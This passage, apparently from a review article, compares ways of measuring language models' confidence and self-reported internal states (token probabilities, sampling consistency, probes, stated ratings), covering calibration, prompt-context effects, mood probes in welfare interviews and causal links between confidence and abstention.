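| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 0.541 | 0.736 | 0.665 | 0.806 |

By RCC, QwQ was least confident about the legal and story questions. By sampling, it was most confident about exactly those two.

The choice of estimate also affects which model looks more faithful. Gani and colleagues average F so that every part of the confidence range a model uses counts equally. On this average, the DeepSeek model scores higher than QwQ under RCC (0.771 to 0.734) and DeepConf (0.784 to 0.759), but QwQ scores slightly higher under sampling (0.674 to 0.660).

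They then checked whether more decisive traces had higher internal confidence. Across traces, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.631 with DeepConf but only 0.104 with sampling. For single steps, the correlations were 0.445 with DeepConf, 0.210 with RCC and 0.163 with sampling.

These figures relate each estimate to the wording of the trace, not to the other estimates. Given correlations of 0.631 and 0.104 with that wording, DeepConf and sampling could correlate with each other anywhere between −0.71 and 0.84. This rules out near-perfect agreement but is compatible with a close relationship. A direct correlation between the estimates would have been more informative.

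### One legal question

In one of their examples, the trace stays the same and only the estimate changes. QwQ had to decide whether a sentence from a court opinion overruled an earlier holding. The sentence said that people do not decline to serve under a power of attorney just because they haven't used it yet, and QwQ correctly answered no. In the trace, it wrote that it was uncertain because it had no details of earlier cases, and at one point it reconsidered. The average decisiveness of the trace was 0.565.

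| Estimate | Average confidence | F |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConf | 0.676 | 0.870 |
| RCC | 0.726 | 0.747 |
| Sampling | 0.880 | 0.615 |

A grader who used DeepConf would call this trace fairly faithful, while one who used sampling would conclude that the model sounded much less sure than it was. F is lower than a comparison of the averages would suggest because it averages the size of the gap at each step, so steps where the model sounds too sure do not cancel out steps where it sounds too unsure. With RCC, the averages differ by 0.161, but the average gap per step is 0.253.

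The high sampling figure may not indicate confidence about the law. If a step expresses doubt, such as "I don't know whether there was an earlier case", and the model would express the same doubt in nine continuations out of ten, the step gets a confidence of 0.9. The model is then consistently unsure, and its cautious wording is accurate. When Yona and colleagues introduced F, they applied it to factual claims, where repetition plausibly indicates confidence in the claim rather than consistent doubt.

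Gani and colleagues give another example, in which the less careful reasoning had the more stable answer. In one story, a logbook moves from the passenger cabin to the cockpit, and the question is where a character named Charles would look for it. QwQ followed the book to the cockpit in three steps and answered incorrectly with a sampling confidence of 1.000. The DeepSeek model took 147 steps to distinguish where the book was from where Charles would expect it, and answered correctly with a sampling confidence of 0.535. A long trace offers many reasonable next steps, so low sampling confidence can reflect several ways to proceed rather than uncertainty about the conclusion.

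### Calibration error and resolution

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared stated confidence, probes and sampling consistency, and preregistered their hypotheses. They tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on six sets of questions: well-known facts, obscure facts, adversarially written factual questions, school arithmetic, easier competition mathematics and harder competition mathematics. They call each of the 30 combinations of model and task a cell, and each cell had 500 questions.

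Pooled across cells, the raw stated confidence hardly correlated with the probe's score (0.086). Sampling and the probes agreed moderately in most cells, but Ghosh and colleagues trained the probes to predict whether the model's ten sampled answers would disagree more than usual. A perfect probe would match the sampling result every time, so the agreement mostly measures how well the training worked, and the two measures are not independent evidence against the stated confidence.

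They also compared how the three measures relate to correct answers, using a method that Allan Murphy developed for weather forecasts. It starts from the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. After sorting N forecasts into bins, the score breaks down approximately as

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

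reliability = Σ_k (n_k / N) (p_k − y_k)²

resolution = Σ_k (n_k / N) (y_k − ȳ)²

uncertainty = ȳ (1 − ȳ)

Here n_k is the number of forecasts in bin k, p_k is their average, y_k is the share of right answers in the bin, and ȳ is the share of right answers overall. Reliability measures how far the stated numbers are from the actual rates, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well the bins separate questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the questions and the model's answers, and is the same for every measure.

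On the 842 test questions that had all three measures, the models were right 28.15% of the time. A forecaster who always gave that figure would have perfect reliability, zero resolution and a Brier score of 0.202.

| Measure | Calibration error | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.0017 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.0022 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
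| Sampling | 0.068 | 0.0081 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Sampling has the worst calibration error, but it has twice the resolution of stated confidence and the best overall score. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that its calibration suffers because ten samples give a coarse figure, often near 0 or 1. Stated confidence has a low calibration error for much the same reason as the constant forecaster. After adjustment to match each cell's accuracy, it never rose above 0.5 in nine of the ten cells these questions came from. It also gets some of its resolution from that adjustment, because a forecaster who knew only each cell's average accuracy would still separate easy tasks from hard ones.

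Stated confidence and the probe have almost the same calibration error here, but the probe separates right from wrong answers much better. Similar calibration error therefore does not show that two measures are interchangeable.

### Differences of scale

Some of the disagreement in these studies arises simply because DeepConf's score is not a probability, even though it falls between 0 and 1. If the five most likely tokens have probabilities of 90%, 5%, 3%, 1% and 0.5%, the score is 0.41. If one token has 99.9% and the next four share the rest equally, it is about 0.83. If five tokens have 20% each, it is 0.20, the lowest possible value, so a passage that sounds completely unsure can never match its reference. The score can even rise with uncertainty. If a hundred tokens have 1% each, the top five give 0.58. Gani and colleagues acknowledge that the score works only while the probability stays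 concentrated on a few tokens.

They chose the divisor of 8 after looking at the range of scores in early experiments. Another divisor would have been just as defensible, and it would have changed the grades. In an invented trace with three steps:

| Step | Decisiveness | Raw score | Divided by 8 | Divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 7.2 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 5.6 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
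| 3 | 0.40 | 4.0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Average F | | | 0.87 | 0.98 |

F rises from 0.87 to 0.98 even though the trace and the model's probabilities are the same. The rank correlation between decisiveness and confidence is 1 in both columns. Any strictly increasing function g leaves this correlation unchanged, because g preserves the order of the items and rank correlation depends only on order, whereas |D − g(C)| depends on the particular g. For averages over many steps, only linear changes of scale are guaranteed to preserve the order, since stretching one part of the range can move one trace's average past another's.

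Differences in F between estimates are therefore weak evidence that the estimates measure different things. Claims that a model generally understates or overstates its confidence also depend on where each scale places its values. Gani and colleagues found that internal confidence exceeded decisiveness in 65.4% of examples and fell short in 26.9% under RCC, compared with 46.4% and 44.7% under sampling.

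Stated confidence has the same problem. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports average confidence ratings 25 to 60 percentage points above average token probability on the same questions. If a model added 30 points to every rating, F would fall by up to 0.3, but the ratings would still put the questions in the right order.

The gap matters because a user who reads "90%" will take it literally, but it is easily corrected by learning the conversion. A conversion can't fix the 0.104 rank correlation between decisiveness and sampling, because rank correlation already ignores differences in scale.

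### Noise and pooled results

Measures of the same quantity can also disagree because each contains random error. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that a model's ratings of the same answers in two separate runs correlated at only 0.63. In the second run the prompt supplied the answer, so not all of the difference is random. Still, a rating that changes this much between runs cannot track any reference closely.

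Sampling is noisy too. If 70% of a model's continuations agree in the long run, an estimate from ten of them will typically be off by about 14 percentage points. Averaging over 20 steps reduces this to about 3 points. Gani and colleagues found that 20 steps gave nearly the same averages over whole datasets as 100, but a single trace's score could still be unreliable, especially if most traces have similar averages.

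The reported correlations provide a rough test of this explanation. Averaging over a trace cancels independent errors, so if noise in single steps were hiding a strong relationship, the correlation should be higher across whole traces. The correlation with decisiveness rose from 0.445 to 0.631 for DeepConf but fell from 0.163 to 0.104 for sampling. Random error is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the low sampling figure, though a judge model that repeatedly makes the same mistake could contribute.

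Pooling different tasks can make measures look closer than they are. Two measures might both average 0.8 on an easy task and 0.2 on a hard one, while varying independently by about 0.05 within each task. They would correlate at 0.97 across all the questions, even though neither helps predict the other once the task is known. Ghosh and colleagues saw this effect when they adjusted each measure to match the accuracy in each cell. The pooled correlation between stated confidence and the probe rose from 0.086 to 0.83, which they attribute mostly to differences in difficulty between cells.

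Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, found a similar contrast in 30 open models. They compared stated ratings with the probability of the chosen option on eight multiple-choice tasks. When they averaged both measures for each combination of model, task and prompt, the averages correlated at 0.483. Across individual questions within a combination, the correlation averaged 0.135.

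Even the 0.483 correlation came largely from mixing two kinds of model. Models trained to follow instructions scored higher on both measures than base models, which lack that training. The correlation was 0.26 among the base models and about zero among the instruction-trained ones. The relevant figure for someone deciding whether to trust a particular answer is 0.135.

Pooling can also hide agreement. If one model rates everything near 0.9 and another near 0.5, mixing their ratings could obscure a consistent relationship within each model. This may have affected the raw figure of 0.086 from Ghosh and colleagues. It does not affect the 0.135, but many of the instruction-trained models had token probabilities near 1 on most questions and ratings near the top of the scale, as Cacioli's small models did, and so little variation limits how strongly the two measures can correlate.

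### Agreement from shared cues

High agreement also needs checking, because two measures can respond to the same words. Fu and colleagues noticed that token confidence drops around "wait", "however" and "think again". *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) measured this drop in 8,000 mathematical traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. At words such as "Wait", confidence fell to between 1.0 and 1.3 standard deviations below the trace's average and took about 50 tokens to recover.

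A judge scoring decisiveness marks those same words as hesitation. A step that begins with "Wait" therefore tends to score low on both decisiveness and DeepConf, which could account for part of the 0.631 correlation. That part would come from the wording, since many continuations are possible after an interruption, and not from the model's confidence in what it is saying.

The cue may still be meaningful, because models may write "Wait" more often when something has gone wrong. In Mallappa's data, the drop had the same shape in right and wrong traces, but wrong traces contained more hesitation words. On the harder problems, they had 6.7 per thousand tokens, compared with 5.8 in right ones. Computing DeepConf without these words and the 50 tokens after them would show how much of the correlation depends on them.

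Mallappa also found that one version of DeepConf, which scores a trace by its least confident stretch, mostly tracks the trace's length, because a longer trace has more chances to contain a low-confidence stretch. Once Mallappa removed the effect of length, the score no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Gani and colleagues averaged over all the steps, so this finding does not directly undermine their results.

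Probes can pick up surface cues from the question. Ghosh and colleagues compared their probes with a baseline that uses only the words in the question and gives more weight to rare ones. At the earliest layer where each probe worked reliably, it failed to beat the baseline in 12 of 24 cells, including 9 of the 11 that tested factual recall. Both the probe and the baseline can learn, for instance, that the model's answers vary more for certain kinds of question.

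Each probe beat the baseline at its best layer, by an average of about 0.07 AUROC on the recall tasks. That figure is probably a little high, because Ghosh and colleagues picked the best of 21 layers and kept only cells where some layer had beaten the baseline. The result still suggests that the later layers contain information about the model's consistency that the words of the question do not. But in Khanmohammadi and colleagues' comparison, the method that ranked answers best used only the text of the trace, not the hidden states.

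### The disagreement that remains

RCC and sampling rank QwQ's datasets in opposite orders, and this is difficult to dismiss. Each average covers 756 to 1,000 traces, so random error is small, and all the averages come from one model with one prompt. No linear change of scale could explain the reversal, because the datasets with the lowest confidence under RCC have the highest under sampling. The orders probably differ because RCC uses token probabilities, which depend on wording as well as content. Mathematical notation often leaves little choice about the next symbol, while there are many ways to phrase a remark about a story. Sampling is not affected by differences in phrasing that don't change the meaning.

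The difference in resolution between stated confidence and sampling also remains when either measure is rescaled. Rescaling changes the number assigned to each question, but the same questions stay grouped together, apart from small effects of where the bins fall. Stated confidence therefore lacks some of the information about correctness that sampling contains, and rescaling cannot add it.

Some of these gaps arise because the measures concern different parts of the output. RCC and DeepConf concern the next token, prefix-conditioned sampling concerns the next step, and Ghosh and colleagues' sampling concerns the final answer. A model's next step can be predictable when its final answer is not, and it can reach the same answer by several routes, so the measures can disagree without any of them being wrong. Consistent answers can also be incorrect, as with popular misconceptions, where *The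 Confidence Manifold* reports low average semantic entropy for both right answers (0.060) and wrong ones (0.115).

These studies lack a probe that is independent of the other references. If a probe is trained on labels from another measure, its agreement with that measure cannot show that the model has a single internal confidence that all the methods detect.

The evidence also comes mostly from open models, many of them small. The largest model that Ghosh and colleagues tested has 7 billion parameters. Gani and colleagues report all three estimates for two models, the larger of which has 32 billion. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* includes the closed model GPT-5.2, but compares only semantic entropy with confidence stated in words. Results from small models may not carry over to large ones. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the link between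 stated confidence and token probability tended to strengthen with size in base models, but in instruction-trained models, the kind people use, the link stayed the same or weakened as size increased.

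## Does the reading depend on when and how it is taken?

Suppose a researcher chooses token probability as the reference for the composer model's "90% sure". That probability depends on everything the model has read before the answer, so the same answer can have one probability after a bare question and another after one that also asks for a confidence rating. Probes have a similar problem because the hidden states change with every token the model reads. The researcher therefore also has to decide at what point in the text to take the reading.

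### One answer after three prompts

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured how much this decision matters. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, 20 settings in all. Each model had to give its best guess and a probability from 0 to 1 that it was right. They then kept the guess, the stated probability and the verdict on whether the guess was right fixed, and changed only the text before the guess. For each version of the text, they recorded the probability the model assigned to each token of the guess, even where the model would have written something else. The token score is the geometric mean of these probabilities.

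Suppose the question is "Who directed Fight Club?" and the model's guess is "David Fincher". In the bare context, the user's message contains the question and the word "Answer:", and the model's reply starts with the guess. In the second context, "Answer:" moves from the user's message to the start of the reply. In the third, the user's message is the full request for a guess and a probability, and the reply starts with "Guess:". The model originally produced its guess in this third context.

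| Context | Average token score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| "Answer:" opens the reply | 0.185 | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Request for guess and probability | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |

If a model stated 90% confidence in a guess with these average scores, its faithfulness score F would be 0.25 in the bare context and 0.83 in the third.

The average calibration error is almost the same in those two contexts, but only because large changes in opposite directions cancel out. Within a setting, the token score's error changed by an average of 0.287 between contexts, nearly as much as the average gap of 0.304 between the calibration errors of stated and token confidence in the bare context. In 8 of the 20 settings, changing the context reversed whether stated or token confidence was better calibrated.

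Whether the third context improved calibration over the bare one depended on how often the model was right. Token scores were mostly too low in the bare context, and their average was always too high in the third. High scores are more accurate when the model usually answers correctly, so the third context gave better calibration in 8 of the 10 settings with accuracy above 50% and in none of the settings with accuracy below 50%.

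A conversion between scales could correct scores that are too high or too low, but it could not produce the rise in AUROC from 0.568 to 0.757. Suppose a right answer scores 0.10 and a wrong one 0.20 after the bare question, and they score 0.90 and 0.70 after the longer prompt. An increasing conversion that turns 0.10 into 0.90 must turn 0.20 into something above 0.90, not into 0.70. AUROC changes only if some pairs of right and wrong answers change order, and it rose in all 20 settings. Kim and Kang also fitted the best non-decreasing conversion separately in each context, and the Brier score was still better in the third context (0.170 against 0.196).

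The stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.702 throughout. A researcher would conclude that models express their reliability better in words than in token probabilities if they used the bare question, but would conclude the opposite if they used the longer prompt.

### Why the prompt matters

Asking the model to state its confidence as a probability had little effect on the ranking. When Kim and Kang added this request to a prompt that already had everything else, the AUROC fell by 0.002, although the average token score rose from 0.663 to 0.732. An instruction to reply with only a short guess had a much larger effect, raising the AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722 when "Answer:" opened the reply.

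A plausible explanation is that a reading taken in the bare context partly reflects the form of the answer. A chat model given only "Who directed Fight Club?" may tend to reply in a full sentence. "David Fincher" then gets a low score as the opening words, even if the model has no uncertainty about the director. The five ways of naming the composer's birthplace raise the same problem. In a multiple-choice version, where every prompt included an instruction to reply with a letter, the calibration error changed by at most 0.057 for four of the five models. This fits the explanation, though the fifth model still showed a large change.

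The models' guesses score well in the context that produced them because the models always chose the most probable next token. Kim and Kang collected a second guess to each question using the short-answer instruction. The two guesses had nearly equal scores in the bare context, but in the third context the guess produced there scored 0.187 higher. This gap reflects a real difference in how likely the model is to give each guess, not a measurement error. But a threshold set on a model's own answers will be wrong for answers from elsewhere.

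Kim and Kang conclude that no context is neutral and that researchers should choose the one that matches how they will use the score. For grading a self-report, the best candidate is the prompt that produced both the answer and the report, because the model wrote "90%" about that guess in that conversation. To learn how sure a model is when nobody asks about confidence, a researcher could use the short-answer instruction. Switching from that instruction to the third context changed the calibration gap by only 0.113 on average, with no clear reversals.

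The stated confidence can also change with details that ought to be irrelevant. When Kim and Kang supplied correct answers to trivia questions and asked only for the probability, the models gave ratings 0.114 higher for the dataset's main version of an answer than for the first alternative it listed.

These experiments cover short answers in English, and none of the models reasoned before answering. The effect of context was at least as large in four bigger models, with up to 72 billion parameters. It was smaller in base models, where the AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 settings.

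### Before and after the question

A researcher can compute a token probability without asking the model about its confidence, but a model rates its mood only when asked, and the question may change the reading. Martorell and Bianchi therefore read their probes both before and after the question. They used eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and generated 100 ten-turn conversations with each, while another model played the user. After every reply, they added a rating question to a copy of the conversation, so that no question or rating could affect later turns. They repeated this for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity.

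They did not sample a digit for the rating. Instead they averaged the digits from 0 to 9, weighted by their probabilities:

r = Σ_i i · p(i)

If a model gives 5 a probability of 0.7 and 6 a probability of 0.3, the rating is 5.3. This preserves differences that would be lost in a single digit.

The reading before the question is the probe's average score over the model's latest reply. The reading after it is taken when the model is about to write its rating. Martorell and Bianchi tested whether ratings rose with the probe score in each of the 32 combinations of model and state, after allowing for changes over the ten turns. With the reading from before the question, the association was positive and significant in 13 combinations, and the probe explained 2.0% of the variance in their ratings. With the reading from after the question, the association was positive and significant in 19 combinations,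 and the probe explained 13.6%. Both percentages exclude the combinations without a significant positive association, so they overstate how closely the ratings follow the probe overall.

On average, the ratings for wellbeing, interest and focus rose between the first and tenth turns of the conversations, while the corresponding probe scores, measured before the question, fell.

The first reading is an average over many tokens and the second comes from a single token, which might explain the difference. As a control, Martorell and Bianchi read the probe at the start of the model's next reply in the original conversation, where an ordinary user message replaces the rating question. That reading also comes from a single token in the same position, and it had almost no association with the rating.

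Comparing these two positions also shows that the mood question shifts the probe reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous reply produces the same median shift. Martorell and Bianchi describe this as a displacement of the state, but it may not be a change of mood. Both questions require a single-digit answer, whereas the probes were trained on prose replies, so the shift may reflect the kind of answer that is coming. A mood question that invited a full sentence would help separate these explanations.

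The question also changed the order of the scores. This matters more than a uniform shift, which would still leave the happiest conversations with the highest scores. Readings at the start of consecutive replies, with no rating question in between, had a median correlation of 0.50. The reading after the mood question had a median correlation of only 0.12 with the reading after the user's real next message, and the length question gave 0.15. A probe score taken after the question is therefore a poor guide to what the score would have been without it.

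### Grounded but unspecific

Martorell and Bianchi next steered the models along each probe's direction while asking for the rating. The rating changed significantly in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations. The average change between the negative and positive settings was 0.9 to 2.1 points, depending on the state. In the two smallest LLaMA models, they also tried 20 random directions of the same size. The probe's direction had a larger effect than all 20 in only four of eight cases. The ratings respond to the probes' directions, but at least some of the response may come from disturbing the model in any direction.

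The ratings also often tracked the wrong state. After the question, a rating was most strongly associated with its own probe in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and choosing among the four probes at random would give about 8. A test that took the size of the associations into account did show a slightly stronger association with the right probe. Wellbeing did best, with its rating most strongly associated with its own probe in five of the eight models. But in LLaMA 3.1 8B, the happiness rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and only 0.10 with the happiness probe.

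Similarity between the probes explains little of this, since their directions and scores mostly differed. The ratings were more alike than the states they were meant to describe. A model's rating of its own state was associated almost as strongly with its rating of the user's state as with its rating of how "the assistant" seemed. Larger models distinguished themselves from the user better, but their ratings were no more specific to the state they were meant to describe.

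Such a rating may be partly grounded by the criteria for introspection described earlier, because changing the state changes the number. But it can still be wrong about which state the model is in, and a researcher who checked each rating only against its matching probe would miss this.

### Which state is the report about?

One argument for using the state before the question is that someone who asks whether a model was content during a conversation wants to know about the conversation, not the moment when a researcher interrupted it. The state after the question is also unusual, because most users never ask a chatbot to rate its happiness. Martorell and Bianchi point to research on people in which reporting an emotion changed the bodily response to it. They argue that nobody should use a self-report to measure an internal state without evidence that the report tracks the state before the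 question.

A reading taken just before the rating may also be circular. The model computes the logits for the ten digits directly from its final hidden state, so a probe trained on that state could reproduce the rating without measuring any mood. Martorell and Bianchi trained their probes on mood and mostly read them at earlier layers, but they acknowledge that the later reading may partly represent the rating.

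One argument for using the later state is the wording of the question. The model was asked how happy it was "right now", and by the time it answers, "now" is after the question. If a question makes a calm person nervous and the person admits to being nervous, the report is true, and grading it against the earlier calm would penalise an accurate description. The later state also allows a more direct test of whether the report depends on anything inside the model, because the model produces the report from that state.

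The later state is therefore the better reference for judging whether a model describes its current condition faithfully, provided the probe measures something other than the rating the model is about to give. It can support a claim that the rating is grounded, especially when combined with steering experiments. Claims that the model was content before anyone asked, or that it is usually content at work, need readings from ordinary conversations and evidence that the ratings track those readings. If the question is about how the model felt while writing its previous reply, the earlier state is the right reference even for faithfulness.

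This choice may matter less for confidence. In Kim and Kang's experiment, asking for a probability hardly changed how token scores ranked the answers. Martorell and Bianchi cite a finding by Zhang and colleagues that removing the confidence request from a multiple-choice prompt barely changed the answer probabilities of instruction-trained models. There is also evidence that models form their confidence while answering, before anyone asks for it. The large shift in the mood probes may therefore not be typical of all self-reports.

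### Ratings in welfare assessments

The distinction matters in practice for companies that ask models about their own welfare. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic had another model conduct about 40 interviews on each of 41 questions, covering topics such as consciousness, autonomy and the retirement of models. When a question raised a potentially negative aspect of its situation, Mythos 5 rated its sentiment from 1 (highly negative) to 7 (highly positive), with 4 as neutral. Its average rating was 4.51, compared with 4.38 for Claude Opus 4.8.

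How the interviewer asked affected the ratings more than which of these two models was interviewed. When Anthropic told some interviewers to lead the model positively and others to lead it negatively, the average ratings differed by 0.85 points. Ordinary interviews should vary less than these deliberately biased ones, and it is still reasonable to compare models under the same procedure. But the result makes it hard to treat 4.51 as a level of sentiment that exists apart from the interview.

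Anthropic also compared the ratings with 57 emotion probes, read at the start of the reply in which the model gave its rating. The strongest correlations were between 0.3 and 0.4 in size, including 0.40 for "refreshed" and −0.37 for "exasperated". A correlation of 0.40 corresponds to only 16% of the variance in the ranks, and it was the strongest of the 57. Because Anthropic took these readings after the request, they are evidence about the model's state as it gives its rating, but they don't show how the model was doing before the interview.

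An interview can change the reading before any rating takes place. When Anthropic introduced a question as part of an interview by its model welfare team, the emotion probes gave more positive readings. Anthropic considers this consistent with the models' favourable statements about its welfare work. The introduction might have improved the model's mood, or the probes might have responded to friendly words. Anthropic warns that the probes react to surface features of the text. In either case, readings from a welfare interview may be more positive than readings from ordinary work.

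Some of the interview questions are about attitudes, though, and for these the earlier state may be the wrong target. A model that is fixing a program presumably has no active view of its own retirement, just as a person can have a firm opinion about pensions without currently thinking about them. The relevant fact is how the model responds when the topic comes up. Consistency across many interviews is better evidence of this than a mood reading from the preceding conversation, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5's positions were highly consistent.

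A claim about a model's mood during ordinary use needs evidence that does not depend on the rating question. Anthropic collects some by looking at the emotion that models express in training and deployment. For example, it found outbursts of frustration that became less frequent later in the training of Mythos 5. No rating question produced these outbursts, but expressed emotion can differ from an internal state.

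Models are still asked for ratings. Anthropic reported self-rated sentiment for Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, and Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), lists automated interviews among the parts of the next welfare report.

The earlier part of a conversation can also change the ratings. Anthropic added the interview questions to the end of three transcripts in which Mythos 5 had drifted from its usual character during a simulated therapy session. The ratings were more negative than in the standard interviews. Anthropic expects most deployed copies to resemble the interviewed ones because such drift was rare in its tests, but it has not measured how many do.

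## Which quantity does the model itself use?

A researcher who has chosen when to take a reading must still choose which quantity to read. One proposal is to grade the report against the quantity that the model's own processing relies on. In the composer example, the model declined to answer when a wrong answer would have lost it 2 points. If a researcher could change that decision only by altering the quantity the probe measures, the proposal would make the probe the reference for "90% sure".

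The proposal excludes quantities that researchers can decode but that don't affect what the model does. It also fits how people use confidence, since someone who claims to be sure of a fact is normally willing to act on it. To apply the proposal, researchers have to show that a particular quantity guides the model's behavior.

### Answering or abstaining

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* looks for that quantity in decisions about whether to answer. The researchers gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The experiment had four phases:

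1. The model chose an option. The researchers recorded its token confidence, which is the probability of the chosen option after a temperature adjustment that brings probabilities closer to accuracy. In a separate prompt, the model saw its answer and picked one of ten confidence labels.
2. The same questions returned with a fifth option, to abstain.
3. The researchers steered Gemma's hidden states while it answered or abstained.
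4. The prompt told the model to answer only if it was more than T% confident, with T ranging from 0 to 100.

Both confidence measures came from the first phase, before the model had the option to abstain, so they could not simply reflect a decision it had already made.

In the second phase, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. The researchers modelled the chance of abstaining as

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b_0 + b_C C + b_D D)))

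where C is token confidence and D is how easy the question is, measured by how often GPT-4o got it right in 20 runs. The model abstains half the time when the sum in the exponent is zero, which gives an implied threshold of

C* = −(b_0 + b_D D) / b_C

For Gemma, the fitted values were b_0 = 2.692, b_C = −5.575 and b_D = −0.837. At the average D of 0.66, the confidence threshold is 0.38. Abstention falls gradually around this threshold, from about 61% of questions at a confidence of 0.3 to 34% at 0.5.

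The study reports a threshold of about 77% for GPT-4o, but its coefficients for confidence alone (2.746 and −4.871) imply 56%. The main finding doesn't depend on which figure is right. Token confidence predicted GPT-4o's abstentions far better than the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia, with an effect about ten times as large as that of any other factor.

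To steer Gemma, the researchers built a direction from 25 questions on which it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak. On 500 other questions, Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time at the strongest negative setting, about 28% without steering, and 7.0% at the strongest positive setting. A mediation analysis attributed 67.1% of the effect to a shift in probability from the abstention option to the real answers, and 26.2% to a change in how confidence translated into decisions.

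This is convincing evidence that the direction controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it does so through confidence. The researchers selected the 50 questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining (option 5), so the direction may partly represent a tendency to choose option 5. The mediation analysis has a similar problem. Gemma always gave the most probable option, so it abstained whenever option 5 was more probable than every answer. A shift in probability between option 5 and the answers is therefore nearly the same as the decision to abstain, rather than a separate cause of it.

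In the last phase, both the instructed threshold and the confidence from the first phase predicted abstention, but their relative weight varied by model. One extra point of confidence offset 1.80 points of threshold in GPT-4o, 1.05 in DeepSeek and 0.66 in Gemma. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o abstained half the time when the threshold was only 46%. Gemma rarely abstained under the original instruction, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that made it abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. Inferring a model's confidence from its decision to abstain therefore requires knowing how cautious the model is and how it responds to the instruction's wording.

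### Predicting the model and predicting the answer key

Stated confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right, but it improved predictions of abstention even after the researchers accounted for token confidence, difficulty and wording. The last two columns of the table show how much the fit improves when each measure is added to a statistical model that already contains the other. Fit is 0 when the predictors are useless and 1 when they predict every decision perfectly.

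| Model | AUROC for correctness, stated | AUROC for correctness, token | Fit gained from stated | Fit gained from token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.546 | 0.746 | 0.061 | 0.067 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.559 | 0.681 | 0.043 | 0.087 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.604 | 0.703 | 0.035 | 0.031 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.533 | 0.631 | 0.064 | 0.031 |

Gemma's stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, yet it improved the prediction of abstention twice as much as token confidence did. A researcher who chose a reference by its AUROC for correctness would pick token confidence and discard the better predictor of whether Gemma would abstain. The measure that best predicts correctness may therefore not be the one that best describes what guides the model. Even with all the predictors included, the fit was only between 0.155 and 0.233, so much of the variation in abstention remains unexplained.

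*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) measured this difference directly. Four models answered questions and rated their confidence, then decided in a later prompt whether to commit to the answer or abstain. Kumaran subtracted each measure's AUROC for correctness from its AUROC for that decision. Ratings on the ten labels predicted the decision better than they predicted correctness in all eight combinations of model and dataset, with a median difference of 0.13. For token confidence, the median difference was 0.02. In Gemma 4, steering along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed how often the model abstained, which links the ratings to the decision more directly than the earlier steering experiment did.

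Kumaran concludes that stated confidence reflects readiness to commit to an answer more than an estimate of correctness. But Kumaran acknowledges that a noisy estimate of correctness could produce the same pattern if the model abstained whenever the estimate was low. Errors in the estimate would then affect both the rating and the decision, but not whether the answer was right. When Kumaran removed the part of the ratings that token confidence could predict, the remainder still predicted commitment but predicted correctness at close to chance.

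On either account, the rating tracks something the decision also depends on, so the proposal would give it a fairly good grade. The accounts differ on whether the rating expresses what the prompt asked for, which was how likely the answer was to be correct. If it expresses readiness to commit instead, it doesn't answer the prompt's question, even if it predicts the model's behaviour.

Stated and token confidence may each reflect only part of a richer internal state. In Gemma, probes on the hidden state just before the answer accounted for 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% of the variance in token confidence. Adding either measure to the hidden state hardly improved predictions of the other. After the researchers controlled for both measures, the hidden state still predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.77. They do not know what this additional information is, but it does not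 seem to be hidden knowledge of the right answer. A correctness probe on the same state reached an AUROC of only 0.59, and adding it to the two confidence measures did not improve predictions of abstention.

The result for token confidence is unsurprising, because the model computes the options' probabilities from that same position. The result for stated confidence is more informative, because the model gave its rating in a separate prompt. If the researchers are right, the composer model's token probability of 0.62 and its claim to be 90% sure both only partly measure what led it to pass.

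### How a model arrives at a rating

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* investigates where a model's confidence rating comes from. The model might compute its confidence only when asked, by going back to the question and the answer. Or it might form an estimate while processing the answer, store it nearby and retrieve it when asked.

The experiments used a prompt with a question, the model's answer, a line break, instructions for rating the answer, and finally the word "Confidence" and a colon. Because the model draws only on earlier text, the hidden state at the line break cannot reflect the instructions that follow. The researchers intervened on Gemma 3 27B in several ways:

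- They added a direction for high or low confidence. This changed the ratings when they added it at the line break, most strongly in layers 21 to 25, or at the final colon, most strongly in layers 30 to 35. It had no effect one token after the line break.
- They replaced the answer's token vectors with averages, which reduced the model's confidence to the lowest label. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break alone, in layer 25, recovered 24% of the lost confidence. Restoring it one token later recovered none.
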